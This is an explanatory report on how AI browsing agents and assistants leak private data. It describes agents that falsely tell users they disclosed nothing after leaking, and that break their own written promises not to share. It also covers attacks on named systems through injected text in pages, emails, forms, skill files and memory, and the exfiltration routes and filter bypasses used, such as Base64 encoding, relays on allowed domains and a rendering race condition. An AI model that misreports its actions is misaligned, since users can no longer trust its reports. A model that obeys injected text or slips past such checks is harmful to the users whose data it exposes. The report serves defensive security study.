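These results come from text that the researchers wrote by hand. For the open-source agents, they also used an automated method in which one model rewrote the text, a second scored the outcome, and the best versions went into the next round. With BrowserOS on GPT-5.4, the average violation rate on the Reddit pages rose from 20% with handwritten text to 54% with optimised text. The researchers did not test the commercial browsers with optimised text, so the rates for those browsers may be lower than a persistent attacker would achieve.

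The software around the model also affects how often it leaks data. With handwritten text on the X pages, GPT-5.4 leaked in 95% of runs on average in SeeAct, 61% in VisualWebArena and 54% in BrowserOS. BrowserOS warns its model about prompt injection in its standing instructions, which may explain part of the gap. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, leaked in 71% of runs in BrowserOS on the same pages.

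BrowserOS also leaked data on saved copies of real pages. With GPT-5.4, its leak rates ranged from 40% to 98%, so the use of artificial pages doesn't explain the result.

### Owning the page or only posting on it

In the Google Forms column, the attacker writes the whole form. On the other four sites, the attacker can only add a post, issue, message or comment. The commercial browsers leaked data almost every time on the forms and a little over half the time elsewhere. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap, leaking on average 98% of the time on the forms, 54% on X, 45% on Discord and 20% on Reddit.

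The purpose of the page probably matters too, as well as the attacker's control over it. A form exists to collect information, and the user has asked the agent to fill it in, so one more question looks like part of the task. A request to put someone's insurance number in a Reddit reply looks much stranger. SOPBench can't separate the two explanations because it has no forms that the attacker only partly controls and no discussion pages that the attacker owns.

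The older agent SeeAct, running GPT-5.4-mini, complicates the comparison further because it leaked data in 66% of runs on the forms and 89% on GitHub. Newer agents may have become better at resisting odd requests in comments but not questions in a form.

Forms also help an attacker because anyone can use Google's service to put a page of their own questions on a trusted domain. A comment may succeed less often, but a reply that leaks data may be visible to everyone.

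### Framed pages without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also measured accidental leaks, in which an agent's summary of a page includes private data from another site's frame. BrowserOS copied this data into the outer page's text box in every run, across all three models and all nine combinations tested.

This 100% rate applies to an unusual situation, because private pages seldom appear in other sites' frames, for the reasons that make the first Atlas attack difficult. An office portal that displays a payroll or calendar page in a frame might be an exception. The user had also asked for a summary of everything on the page, and some users would expect that to include the frame. The agent followed a plausible reading of its task but did not distinguish between the page's two owners.

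Wang and colleagues observed no violations when the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text. This suggests that the agent is unlikely to type private text from an earlier site into a later one for no reason. But they checked only for exact text, and an agent can reveal a fact without typing it.

### What a click gives away

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested leaks of this kind. Agents were told not to tell any website about the user's other accounts or personal details, then completed two tasks on different sites in one session. The first task required reading a page that contained a private fact about the user. The second site offered several options that each matched a possible value of that fact, and a general option that completed the task equally well.

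In one scenario, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union and then registers the user for a community event. The event's site lets people register through one of several organisations or without one. If the agent registers through the union, the site's operator can infer from its access log that the user is probably a member. Agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching option in 90.3% of sessions.

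Across 20 scenarios and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, agents chose the option that revealed a private fact from their context in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. To rule out a preference for certain options, the researchers varied the fact and shuffled the choices. Agents chose a given option only 1.2% of the time when the fact pointed to a different one. They chose the general option in 87.2% of sessions when they had not visited the first site and in 31.2% when they had.

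Agents often revealed a user's occupation or subscription tier, but seldom the user's bank or health provider. They seem to recognise which bank someone uses as private more readily than a job title, even though the instruction covered both.

These figures include some choices that users might welcome. A clinician who asks for relevant resources may well want the clinicians' collection, despite the general instruction about privacy. The test sites were also simple and synthetic, with options that matched the private facts. Real sites will not always offer such options, although many ask visitors to pick a profession, region or account type.

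*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) ran shopping agents 1,080 times on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each shopping request included personal details, some of them irrelevant to the purchase. For instance, a request for glucose test strips might mention that the user was recently divorced. The researchers counted each time an irrelevant detail showed in what the agent typed or clicked.

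In tests of GPT-4o with the Browser-Use framework on Amazon, researchers counted 905 explicit disclosures through clicks and similar actions, and 182 through typed text. Their headline finding, that agents overshare five times as much through behaviour as through text, comes from this result. But with the same model and framework on eBay, they counted 58 typed disclosures and only 28 through actions. The counts also include harmless details, such as a preference for Bluetooth, and the models tested (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) are now old.

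Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes a September 2025 test in which Comet, a commercial product from Perplexity, copied users' conversation histories into other companies' search boxes. Some of the SPILLage researchers work at Brave, which competes with Perplexity. Comet may have changed since the test.

Asking the agent to be careful did not help much in either study. When Roh and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid irrelevant information, its oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%, though they tried this with only 13 fictional users. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked better and raised the share of completed tasks by up to 17.9 percentage points. Removing them is easy when someone has already labelled them as irrelevant, but harder when an agent finds them in a mailbox halfway through a task.

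### Memory as a carrier

The agents in AgentTell wrote notes as they worked, and these notes help to explain how they carried a private fact from one site to another. The notes included the fact in 93.3% of sessions when the first task required it, and in 25.5% when the agent could finish the task using other details on the page. Once the fact was in the notes, the later leak rate was above 80% in both cases. Keeping unnecessary facts out of the notes might therefore prevent some leaks, although Shahriar and colleagues did not test this.

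Written promises not to share data were much less effective. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned, but it revealed the information anyway in 56.7% of them. Claude, for instance, wrote that it was moving on without sharing the user's subscription plan, then opened the help guide for that plan. In about a third of all sessions in which it leaked data, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. The user can't rely on such a statement without a record of what the agent clicked.

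In AgentTell, nothing carried over from one session to the next, but some browsers keep information for longer. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on past chats from other tabs. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from pages on different sites. A medical result that a user discussed on one site could influence the agent's work on another much later.

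False information can enter by the same route. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this memory poisoning. Suppose a user asks the agent about a phishing page that imitates their bank and gives a false phone number. The agent may recognise the page as fake at the time. But when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent retrieves the false one without the signs that made the page suspicious. A false statement on the page is enough to cause this, without any injection.

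A stored instruction could also cause a leak directly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, give the example of a Reddit page that tells the agent to post the user's bank number the next time it visits Reddit. The agent might refuse when it first reads this, but its safeguards may fail once the instruction is in memory and it is unclear where the instruction came from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not carry out this attack, but they did see signs of the confusion it would require. When they asked Atlas to remember two tabs by name, it mixed in information from other pages.

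### Forms and tools that ask for too much

A site may be able to obtain a user's data by requesting it in a form, without planting an instruction. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied forms that request something the user has not provided. Suppose a user wants to return a purchase and gives the agent the item, the date and the reason. The form also requires a detail that the agent can find only in the user's account. A person might skip the field or abandon the form, but the agent tends to search the account, and it can then use anything it reads there to fill in the other fields.

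Cheong and colleagues found that unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37% across three agent frameworks and several models. They also compared ordinary forms with versions that encouraged fuller answers, for example by suggesting that extra details would reduce follow-up questions. They scored these tests from 0 to 100, combining how many kinds of private data the agent submitted with how sensitive they were. On the returns form, the encouraging text raised the score from 2.6 to 91.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0 to 85.8 for GPT-5.4. Both Gemini models tested on that form stayed at 0, but they completed fewer tasks, and the score covers only completed tasks.

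On the medical form, scores were already between 31 and 77 without any encouragement. These scores partly reflect a strict definition, under which filling in any optional field counts as unauthorised. Many patients would willingly give a family contact, but the family member has not agreed to it, so Cheong and colleagues count such disclosures separately.

Giving the agent the missing detail in advance reduced disclosure by more than half overall, but not in every task. In the travel booking task, several models disclosed more when they had everything they needed, because after completing the required fields they also filled in the optional ones, which they had previously left blank. In the job application task, three models invented an email address when they lacked one, which protected the user's data, but the application failed.

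Even with strict written limits on what they could read and submit, the agents still disclosed something unauthorised in 77% of the tasks they completed. They completed only 30% of their tasks.

WebMCP could make such requests easier for sites to write and harder for users to notice. Each tool that a site offers through WebMCP lists the information (parameters) it accepts. The agent fills in these parameters and calls the tool, so the user may never see a form. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft, not an official web standard, but Chrome for Developers (2026) invites sites to try it in a public trial that began with Chrome 149.

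A site can collect personal data by giving its tools more parameters than they need. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, by Huang (2025) of Microsoft, calls this risk over-parameterisation. In the proposal's example, an agent shopping for a dress supplies the user's size from stored personal information, although the user never mentioned it. A search tool can reasonably ask for size and price, but Huang points out that a site could also ask for age, location and whether the user is pregnant. An agent trying to be helpful might supply these too, and the site could use them to profile someone who had never signed in.

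The agent may have learned such details from other sites or from the user's browsing history, so the tool call can carry them across origins without any injected instruction. Huang presents this as a design concern and gives no measurements. The results for ordinary forms are the nearest evidence. They are fairly directly related, because WebMCP also lets a developer turn an existing web form into a tool by annotating it.

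## The channels through which data leaves

Once private data is in an agent's context, almost any web request can leak it, as the address containing Ines's appointment did. Sites commonly record the addresses that visitors request, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), so the attacker only has to read their own server's log.

Leaks differ in what triggers the request. The trigger determines whether the user has a chance to stop the leak and where someone could find evidence of it.

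| Exit | What the recipient observes | Must a person act? | Where the user's side has a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens an address | The full address, sent from the machine where the agent's tool runs | No | The agent's tool log, and the employer's network log if the tool runs on that network |
| The interface loads an image | The full address, with the user's IP address and browser details | Only by viewing the answer | The employer's network log |
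| A messaging app previews a link | The full address, usually sent from the app company's server | No | The chat history, which contains the link |
| The user clicks a link | The full address, with the user's IP address and browser details | Yes | Browser history and the employer's network log |
| The agent submits a form or posts publicly | The submitted text, often under the user's name | Only if the agent asks for confirmation | The agent's action log and the account's history on that site |
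| A trusted service passes the data on | Whatever the service stores or forwards | Depends on how the data reached the service | A network log containing only the trusted service's name |

Network logs are of limited use here because web traffic is normally encrypted. Unless the employer decrypts it, the log contains the site's name and the time but not the rest of the address, where the data usually is.

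### Requests and posts by the agent

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail. Radware sent a test mailbox an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for research on that day's mail, the agent found an employee's name and home address in another message and opened a URL on Radware's server that contained them.

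Nothing appeared on the user's screen. The request came from OpenAI's cloud, so the employer's web gateway and the monitoring software on the user's computer could not record it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. An agent that runs in the user's own browser sends its requests from the user's machine, so the employer has at least some chance of finding them.

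A post or form submission is easier to find but harder to recognise as a leak. Willison describes an attack on Atlassian's MCP server in which an outsider files a support ticket containing planted text. When an employee asks an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent puts internal data in its reply, which the outsider can read. In the account's history, the leak looks like an ordinary reply to a ticket.

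Asking the user before each submission helps only if the software can recognise a submission. OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, usually asked first, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger got around this in February 2025 with a text box that sent its contents to the server as the agent typed.

### Leaks through the program that displays the answer

An agent with no network tools can still leak data through the user's browser. The model often writes its answer in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the application turns into a formatted page. If the answer includes an image, the browser fetches it from the address the model wrote. Microsoft (2025) explains that an attacker can plant text that makes the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains private data. The browser sends the data to that server when it displays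 the answer. The agent's tool log does not show the request because the browser made it.

Loading an image from an outside server also gives that server information about the user. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026, describes a test in which ChatGPT summarised a web page and included such an image in its answer. It reports that whenever the answer appeared, the server recorded the time, the user's IP address and browser type, and in some cases the referring page. The image's address was fixed in advance and contained nothing from the chat, but the request for the image could still confirm that a particular person had read a particular page through ChatGPT.

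A link in the answer works the same way, but the user has to click it. A careful user can inspect the address first, though encoding can make the data in it unrecognisable.

The display can also happen later and in a different program. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork normally asks before sending an email or a Teams message, but not when the recipient is the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates an attack that uses five lines added to an 81-line skill file, a set of instructions that a user uploads for a recurring job. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent sent them a Teams message containing images. The image addresses included download links for the user's files, and opening the message sent those links to the attacker. Anyone with such a link can download the file, so a short image request was enough to expose a whole document.

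The attack worked in all five trials. Cowork's activity view listed the Teams message but did not show its contents, even when the user clicked on that step, so a user checking the agent's work there would not have found the leak.

Switching off web search may not close these channels either. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how the Rovo assistant leaked support tickets and internal documents without the user clicking anything, despite an organisation-wide control on web search.

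### Link previews in messaging apps

Many people now talk to agents through messaging apps, which often fetch any link in a message to display the page's title and a thumbnail. Rehberger warned in August 2024 that this could leak data. In Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, he posted a link to his own server through a Slack app. Slack fetched it automatically, and his server logged the request from Slack's link-expanding program. If planted text had made a chatbot add part of the conversation to the link, that part of the conversation would have been in the log too. In a note on the warning, Willison (2024) pointed out that Discord also fetches links.

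The security company PromptArmor returned to the problem in 2026 with *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, which explains that a link preview makes the same kind of network request as a click, so the data leaves as soon as the agent replies. OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the affected platforms. PromptArmor also ran a public site where people could test their own combinations of agent and app. The site could detect whether an app fetched the link, but not how often an injection would make a given model write one.

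The messaging company's server normally makes the request, so the employer's network log will not contain it. The best evidence is the message itself, if nobody has deleted it.

Developers can prevent the leak fairly easily. Slack lets an app turn off previews for each message it posts, and OpenClaw has a setting that turns them off in Telegram. Users lose a thumbnail but can still open the link. But this works only if the agent's developer knows that the messaging app makes previews and the app offers a way to disable them. PromptArmor suggests that messaging companies let users turn previews off for individual chats or channels.

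### Silent Egress

Previews can also bring an attack in. Many assistants automatically fetch web addresses that appear in a conversation and put each page's title and description in the model's context. The user may never see this text, some of which exists only in the page's code. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, February 2026) calls an attack through such text "implicit prompt injection" and measures how often it leads an agent to send data out.

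Researchers built a small assistant in Python and ran it on their own machines with qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model. The model's context contained a made-up secret, such as an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the assistant could make web requests. One local server supplied the hostile pages, and another recorded any request that reached the attacker's address.

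The researchers planted the instruction in the page's title, its metadata (the description and similar fields), its body, or the text of a link. The page was either at the address the user gave or behind a chain of up to three redirects. The instruction asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The attacker received a request in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). When the page was at the original address and the instruction asked for a single request, the attack succeeded in every run where the instruction was in the title, body or link text, and in 97% of runs where it was in the metadata. Redirects made almost no difference. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

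In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless. As in Ines's case, the agent summarised the page as asked, and the secret left in a separate request.

The researchers then tested defences against one version of the attack, in which the page body contained the instruction and the agent sent the secret in a single request.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
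|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Standing instruction not to obey web content | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both | 57% |
| List of allowed domains | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious domains and words in the address | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "secret" or "token" | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% |

The results for the instruction and the tags are evidence that this model is easy to mislead. The zeros are harder to interpret because the test was easy for the filters. The attacker's domain was clearly outside the allowed list, and one filter blocked addresses containing "collect", a word the researchers had used in their own attack addresses. With the filter for random-looking values, the agent did not try to send anything. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such values when a filter is active, but a filter that checks finished requests should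 not change what the model tries to do.

### Splitting the data

Lan and colleagues call the four-piece version "sharded exfiltration". Each request contains a few characters, and the attacker joins them afterwards. They measured leakage with Leak@k, the share of all runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first k outgoing requests. Leak@1, which covers only the first request, fell from 0.967 when the agent sent the secret whole to 0.263 when it split the secret, a drop of 73%.

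Part of this drop came from failed attacks. A request reached the attacker in about 99% of runs when the secret was sent whole but only 77% when it was split, probably because the instructions were longer and the model had to track the pieces.

The scores are also inconsistent. Any run that counts towards Leak@1 must count towards Leak@3, so Leak@3 can't be lower, yet the paper gives a lower Leak@3 of 0.158 for the split attacks. Under the paper's rules, a single fragment is enough for a run to count, which should have kept Leak@1 close to 77%. The scoring may have missed some fragments. The 73% is therefore a rough sign that split data is harder to spot, and it does not mean that 73% less data left. The researchers don't report how often all four pieces arrived, so the share of secrets an attacker could have rebuilt is unknown.

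The researchers conclude that splitting a secret across requests gets it past simple data-loss checks, which are filters that look for sensitive text in outgoing traffic. They tested the filters only against whole secrets, but the filters' rules support the conclusion. One filter looked for random-looking values but ignored any of ten characters or fewer, and each fragment had four. Another looked for the word "secret", which does not appear in a request containing only "SECR".

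Lan and colleagues accept that their testbed favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the standing instructions were minimal, and the software passed on raw page text. They tested only ordinary web requests and one small model, though they argue that a stronger model might be more vulnerable because it follows instructions better. Khodayari and colleagues found that closed-source models rarely obeyed the crude injections they collected from the live web, so the 88% rate should not be taken as an estimate for commercial products. The finding that a leak can accompany a harmless answer is more likely to apply to those products, since it depends on the agent being able to make requests separately from writing its answer.

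### Requests that give away data without containing it

A request can reveal private data without containing it. If the data affects which request the agent sends, or whether it sends one, an observer who knows this can learn something about the data from what the agent sends. This indirect leak is a side channel. A request leaks information when P(request | data = a) differs from P(request | data = b) for two possible values a and b of the data.

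Microsoft describes the smallest leak, in which planted text makes an agent call a tool or not, depending on a private fact. This reveals one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a stranger's text makes Ines's agent open a certain recipe page only if her mailbox contains a message from a hospital. The request looks the same as anyone else's, but if the stranger can see the page's log and knows that her agent read the text, they can infer from a visit that she has such a message. The absence of a visit is also some evidence that she doesn't.

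An agent can leak a longer secret by opening a series of fixed addresses. After earlier attacks, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as supplied. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this. The attacker's email supplied a fixed address for each letter and digit, and the agent opened the ones that spelled out the private text. Further sets of addresses marked each character's position. The attacker could then read the text from the order of visits in their log, even though ChatGPT never wrote private data into an address. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025.

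In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used a similar method against Claude. Claude's fetching tool could follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a site of nested links, each standing for a letter. The links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. How much an attacker can learn in this way depends on how many addresses the agent can choose from and how many it may open.

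An agent can leak data through a side channel even without planted text. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies research agents that people run on their own computers, partly for privacy. These agents visit 70 to 140 domains per question. An internet provider can't read the encrypted pages but can usually see which domains the agent visits and when. A model trained on other people's questions used only these traces to recover nearly three quarters of a prompt's content, by the researchers' own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, it inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that domain names are visible on the network. Decoy traffic and limits on which sites the agent visited made the attack 29% less effective on average.

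### Approved domains and filters on outgoing text

A list of allowed domains controls where a request goes first. Preventing a leak requires that nobody unauthorised can learn anything from the request after it arrives, which is much harder to ensure. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on an approved domain can end on the attacker's. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an approved Microsoft Teams address relayed the data (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

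Other services store the data where the attacker can collect it. The Superhuman mail leak was possible because the program allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses that domain and saves answers written into an address, so a request for an "image" could fill in the attacker's form. Willison describes two more cases:

- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed its browser to visit webhook.site by default. Anyone can create an address there and read the requests that reach it.
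- Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor supplied the agent with an attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

In the Claude Cowork case, data went to the right domain but the wrong account. A list of domains can't distinguish between two customers of the same service, so it is safest for sites where outsiders can't store or read anything. Even then, a visit may reveal something to anyone who can observe it.

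Data can also leave through a Domain Name System (DNS) lookup, before any connection to a site, as in Trail of Bits' test with a non-existent subdomain. An attacker who runs the DNS server for a domain receives any data in the names looked up under it. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported in September 2026 that this method exposed customer data from Salesforce's agents. A control that checks only page requests would miss the lookup, which would appear in the DNS log.

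Filters that look for private text in outgoing requests have a different weakness, because the agent can change the text first. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research would not put a name and address into the link as plain text, but it reliably included them once Radware's email told it to encode them in Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Radware found that the software carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking string. A filter could decode Base64, but an attacker can ask for a different encoding. A filter would have found no private text in ZombieAgent's requests, because the attacker had written every web address in advance.

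Lan and colleagues suggest comparing requests across a whole session and limiting how many an agent may send. These measures could expose a long run of visits to one unfamiliar site, but they would be less effective against the leak of a short secret. A research agent that opens a hundred pages in an ordinary task could spell out a surname in fewer than ten more.

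## Controls on what the application displays

An application can check an agent's answer before the browser acts on it. To stop an image from leaking data through its address, the developer can remove the image from the answer, restrict the hosts that the page may load images from, or have the company's own server fetch images for the browser. Between June 2025 and August 2026, security researchers published four attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants that show how these controls fail and which leaks they don't cover.

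### What each control checks, and when

A model generates its answer a few words at a time. The application usually converts the text to HTML and displays it as it arrives. The browser requests an image as soon as it finds one in the HTML.

| Control | What it checks | When it acts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitising the answer | Links, images and other markup | Before the browser displays the answer, or too late if the developer puts the steps in the wrong order | Markup in a form the filter does not recognise |
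| Content security policy | The host that an image or other resource would come from | When the browser is about to request it | A permitted host that passes the data on |
| Image proxy | The full address of the image | When the browser asks the proxy for the image | Data in any address that the proxy will fetch |

Sanitising means removing markup that could make the browser do something unwanted, or turning it into plain text. A filter that searches the model's text for links has to recognise every notation that the application will convert into a link. It is safer to convert the text first and then keep only the elements on a short permitted list, because the filter then works on the structure that the browser will receive.

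A content security policy (CSP) is a list of hosts that a page may load images, scripts and other resources from. The site sends the list with the page and the browser enforces it, so the policy applies however the image got into the answer. If a permitted host redirects the browser to one that isn't on the list, the browser blocks the second request. But if the permitted host fetches the second address itself, the browser cannot block that request. A list of image hosts also has no effect on links that the user clicks.

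With an image proxy, the browser requests every image from the application's own server, which fetches it from the outside site. This hides the user's IP address and browser details from that site, but not data written into the image's address, because the proxy sends the address along with its request. A signed proxy can prevent this by refusing any address that doesn't carry the application's cryptographic signature. The signature helps only if the application signs addresses from a source it trusts, such as its own image library, rather than whatever the model writes.

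Reddy and Gujral list in a table which controls should stop which steps of an attack like EchoLeak. They expect a strict CSP or a signed proxy to stop images from loading automatically. They expect a filter on the answer's format to catch disguised links but not the image request. These are predictions, since they ran no experiments.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit by sending a user an email. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, worded its email as an ordinary business request, which got it past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The text of the email then made Copilot write private data into a web address in its answer.

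Copilot removed external links from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual Markdown format, which puts the address directly after the link text. It missed reference-style links, which put a short label there and give the address elsewhere in the text, so it didn't protect users when the model wrote one.

The user would still have had to click the link, so the researchers used a reference-style image, which the browser tries to load automatically. Copilot's CSP blocked that request because the attacker's server was not on its list of allowed hosts. The list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web addresses to make previews, so the researchers pointed the image at this service and gave it the attacker's address to fetch. The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the policy could protect the data only if the allowed hosts did not send it elsewhere.

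Reports describe EchoLeak as a "zero-click" attack because the user didn't have to click on anything in the email or the answer. But in Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction, the user had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) instead describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background. According to Aim Labs, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved.

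Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman writes that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from content that comes in from outside. They don't say whether Microsoft also removed the Teams service from the list.

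Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. But Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### Reprompt

The data-security company Varonis found the other three attacks, each of which began when a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link. *Reprompt* (2026) describes one of them, against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. As in LayerX's attack on Comet, a parameter in the link contained the attacker's prompt, and Copilot ran it. Microsoft had, in effect, assumed that a prompt in the user's text box came from the user.

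Copilot then leaked the data by opening web addresses that contained it. Copilot normally needed a reason to open an address, and it could remove private data from the address first. Varonis gave it a reason by presenting the request as part of a puzzle, and got around the removal by having Copilot do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but not from the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft checked only the first request to save time.

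The attacker's server could reply to each request with a new question, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would ask for. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack continued after the user closed the chat.

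Controls on the displayed answer would not have prevented this leak. Copilot made the requests itself, so the data did not have to appear in the answer, and the browser's CSP did not apply.

Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis confirms the patch but doesn't describe it, and says the flaw did not affect organisations using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

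### SearchLeak

Five months later, Varonis's *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that used the same kind of link against Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. The link's parameter was meant to contain a search query, but Copilot also followed instructions in it. The instructions in Varonis's link made Copilot find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image.

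Microsoft sanitised the answer by wrapping it in a code block, which makes the browser display markup as text, but it did so only after Copilot had finished writing. While the answer was still arriving, the browser treated the markup as part of the page and requested the image. This kind of flaw is called a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two steps happens first.

The page's CSP would have blocked an image from the attacker's server, but it allowed images from any Bing host. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its servers fetch that picture to analyse it. Varonis pointed the image at this search feature and supplied an address that contained the subject line and led to Varonis's own server. When the browser loaded the image from Bing, Bing's servers requested that address, which sent the subject line to Varonis.

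In the example Varonis published, the subject line contained a security code. If the code is still valid when the attacker reads it, it could be enough to take over an account. Varonis writes that the attack could reach anything the user could open through Copilot, including email text, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, lists the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) as already fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do. Varonis published its account on 15 June. The attack needed all three weaknesses, so repairing any one of them would have stopped it. Microsoft doesn't state in its record which ones it repaired.

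### Why the SearchLeak ratings differ

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical", the highest level on its own severity scale. It also gave the flaw 6.5 out of 10, a medium score, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, a high score.

The two CVSS scores differ only on whether the victim has to do something. For a flaw of this type, CVSS 3.1 adds a number for impact to a number for exploitability and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. Both organisations recorded a high loss of confidentiality and no other damage, which gives an impact of 3.60. They also agreed that an attacker could work over the network, without an account and without special conditions. This gives

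exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

where U is 0.62 if the victim has to act and 0.85 if not. Microsoft counted the click, so its sum is 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, which rounds up to 6.5. The NVD recorded no user interaction, and its sum of 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49 rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft's score fits the published attack better than the NVD's 7.5, since Varonis's link did nothing until someone clicked it. The score history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on the tracking site cvefeed.io, dates the NVD's score to 8 June, a week before Varonis explained the attack. The official description was then a single sentence that did not mention a click, although Microsoft's score already included one. The Next Web reported that both records showed 6.5, but the score history contradicts this, and vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) also attributes the 7.5 to the NVD.

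The "Critical" label comes from a separate scale, so it doesn't conflict with either number. The attack needed one click and could expose a whole mailbox, but it no longer works. Those facts are more useful than the ratings for deciding how urgently to respond.

### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot Personal. Here the link parameter used in Reprompt only filled in the text box, so the user still had to press Enter. A second, undocumented parameter removed that step. Varonis found it by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Copilot named the parameter in its answer and described the protections that were supposed to have disabled it, but a link that used the parameter still ran the prompt.

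The prompt could then make Copilot search any outside accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. The user had authorised Copilot to read these accounts, and Microsoft designed it on the assumption that each search would come from the user. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. The attack sent data out by having Copilot summarise a web page whose address contained the data in Base64. Varonis writes that this request looked the same on the network as any other page request from Copilot. As with Reprompt, the data didn't leave through the displayed answer.

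CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's long-term memory. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile page, hidden text on the page could add an instruction to the memory, while the user received an ordinary summary. The instruction would remain until the user deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one demonstration, Varonis used this to make Copilot play down a known security flaw. Varonis writes that a stored instruction could also make Copilot forward its output, but doesn't demonstrate it. Checking the summary for links or images would not have revealed the change to the memory.

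Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft patched it on its servers on 18 August 2026 and published an advisory the same day (CVE-2026-24301; Microsoft, 2026). TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that the details of the fix are not public, and speculates that Microsoft told Copilot not to explain its safeguards. Such an instruction might make the next flaw harder to find, but it would not stop a link that already worked.

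Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 8.8, well above SearchLeak's, although both attacks required a click. The difference comes from high ratings for damage to integrity and availability. The changes to memory could explain the integrity rating, but Varonis describes no loss of availability.

### Whether anyone used these flaws to steal data

No attacker is known to have used any of the four. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, and its record for SearchLeak lists the flaw as not exploited. In *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack*, iTnews found no reports that anyone had exploited Reprompt, and Varonis saw no evidence of attacks using CoSnitch.

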